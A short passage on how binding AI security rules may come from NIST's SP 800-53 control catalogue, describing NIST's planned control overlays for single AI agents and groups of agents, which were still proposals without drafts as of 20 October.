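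Binding rules will most likely come from SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls. US federal agencies already have to choose controls from it for most of their systems. NIST is now preparing overlays for the catalogue. Its *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines an overlay as a fully specified set of controls adapted to a particular use. The project's page, titled *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* since October 2026, lists one overlay for single agents and another for groups of agents. Both were still proposals on 20 October, and the page had no draft of either.
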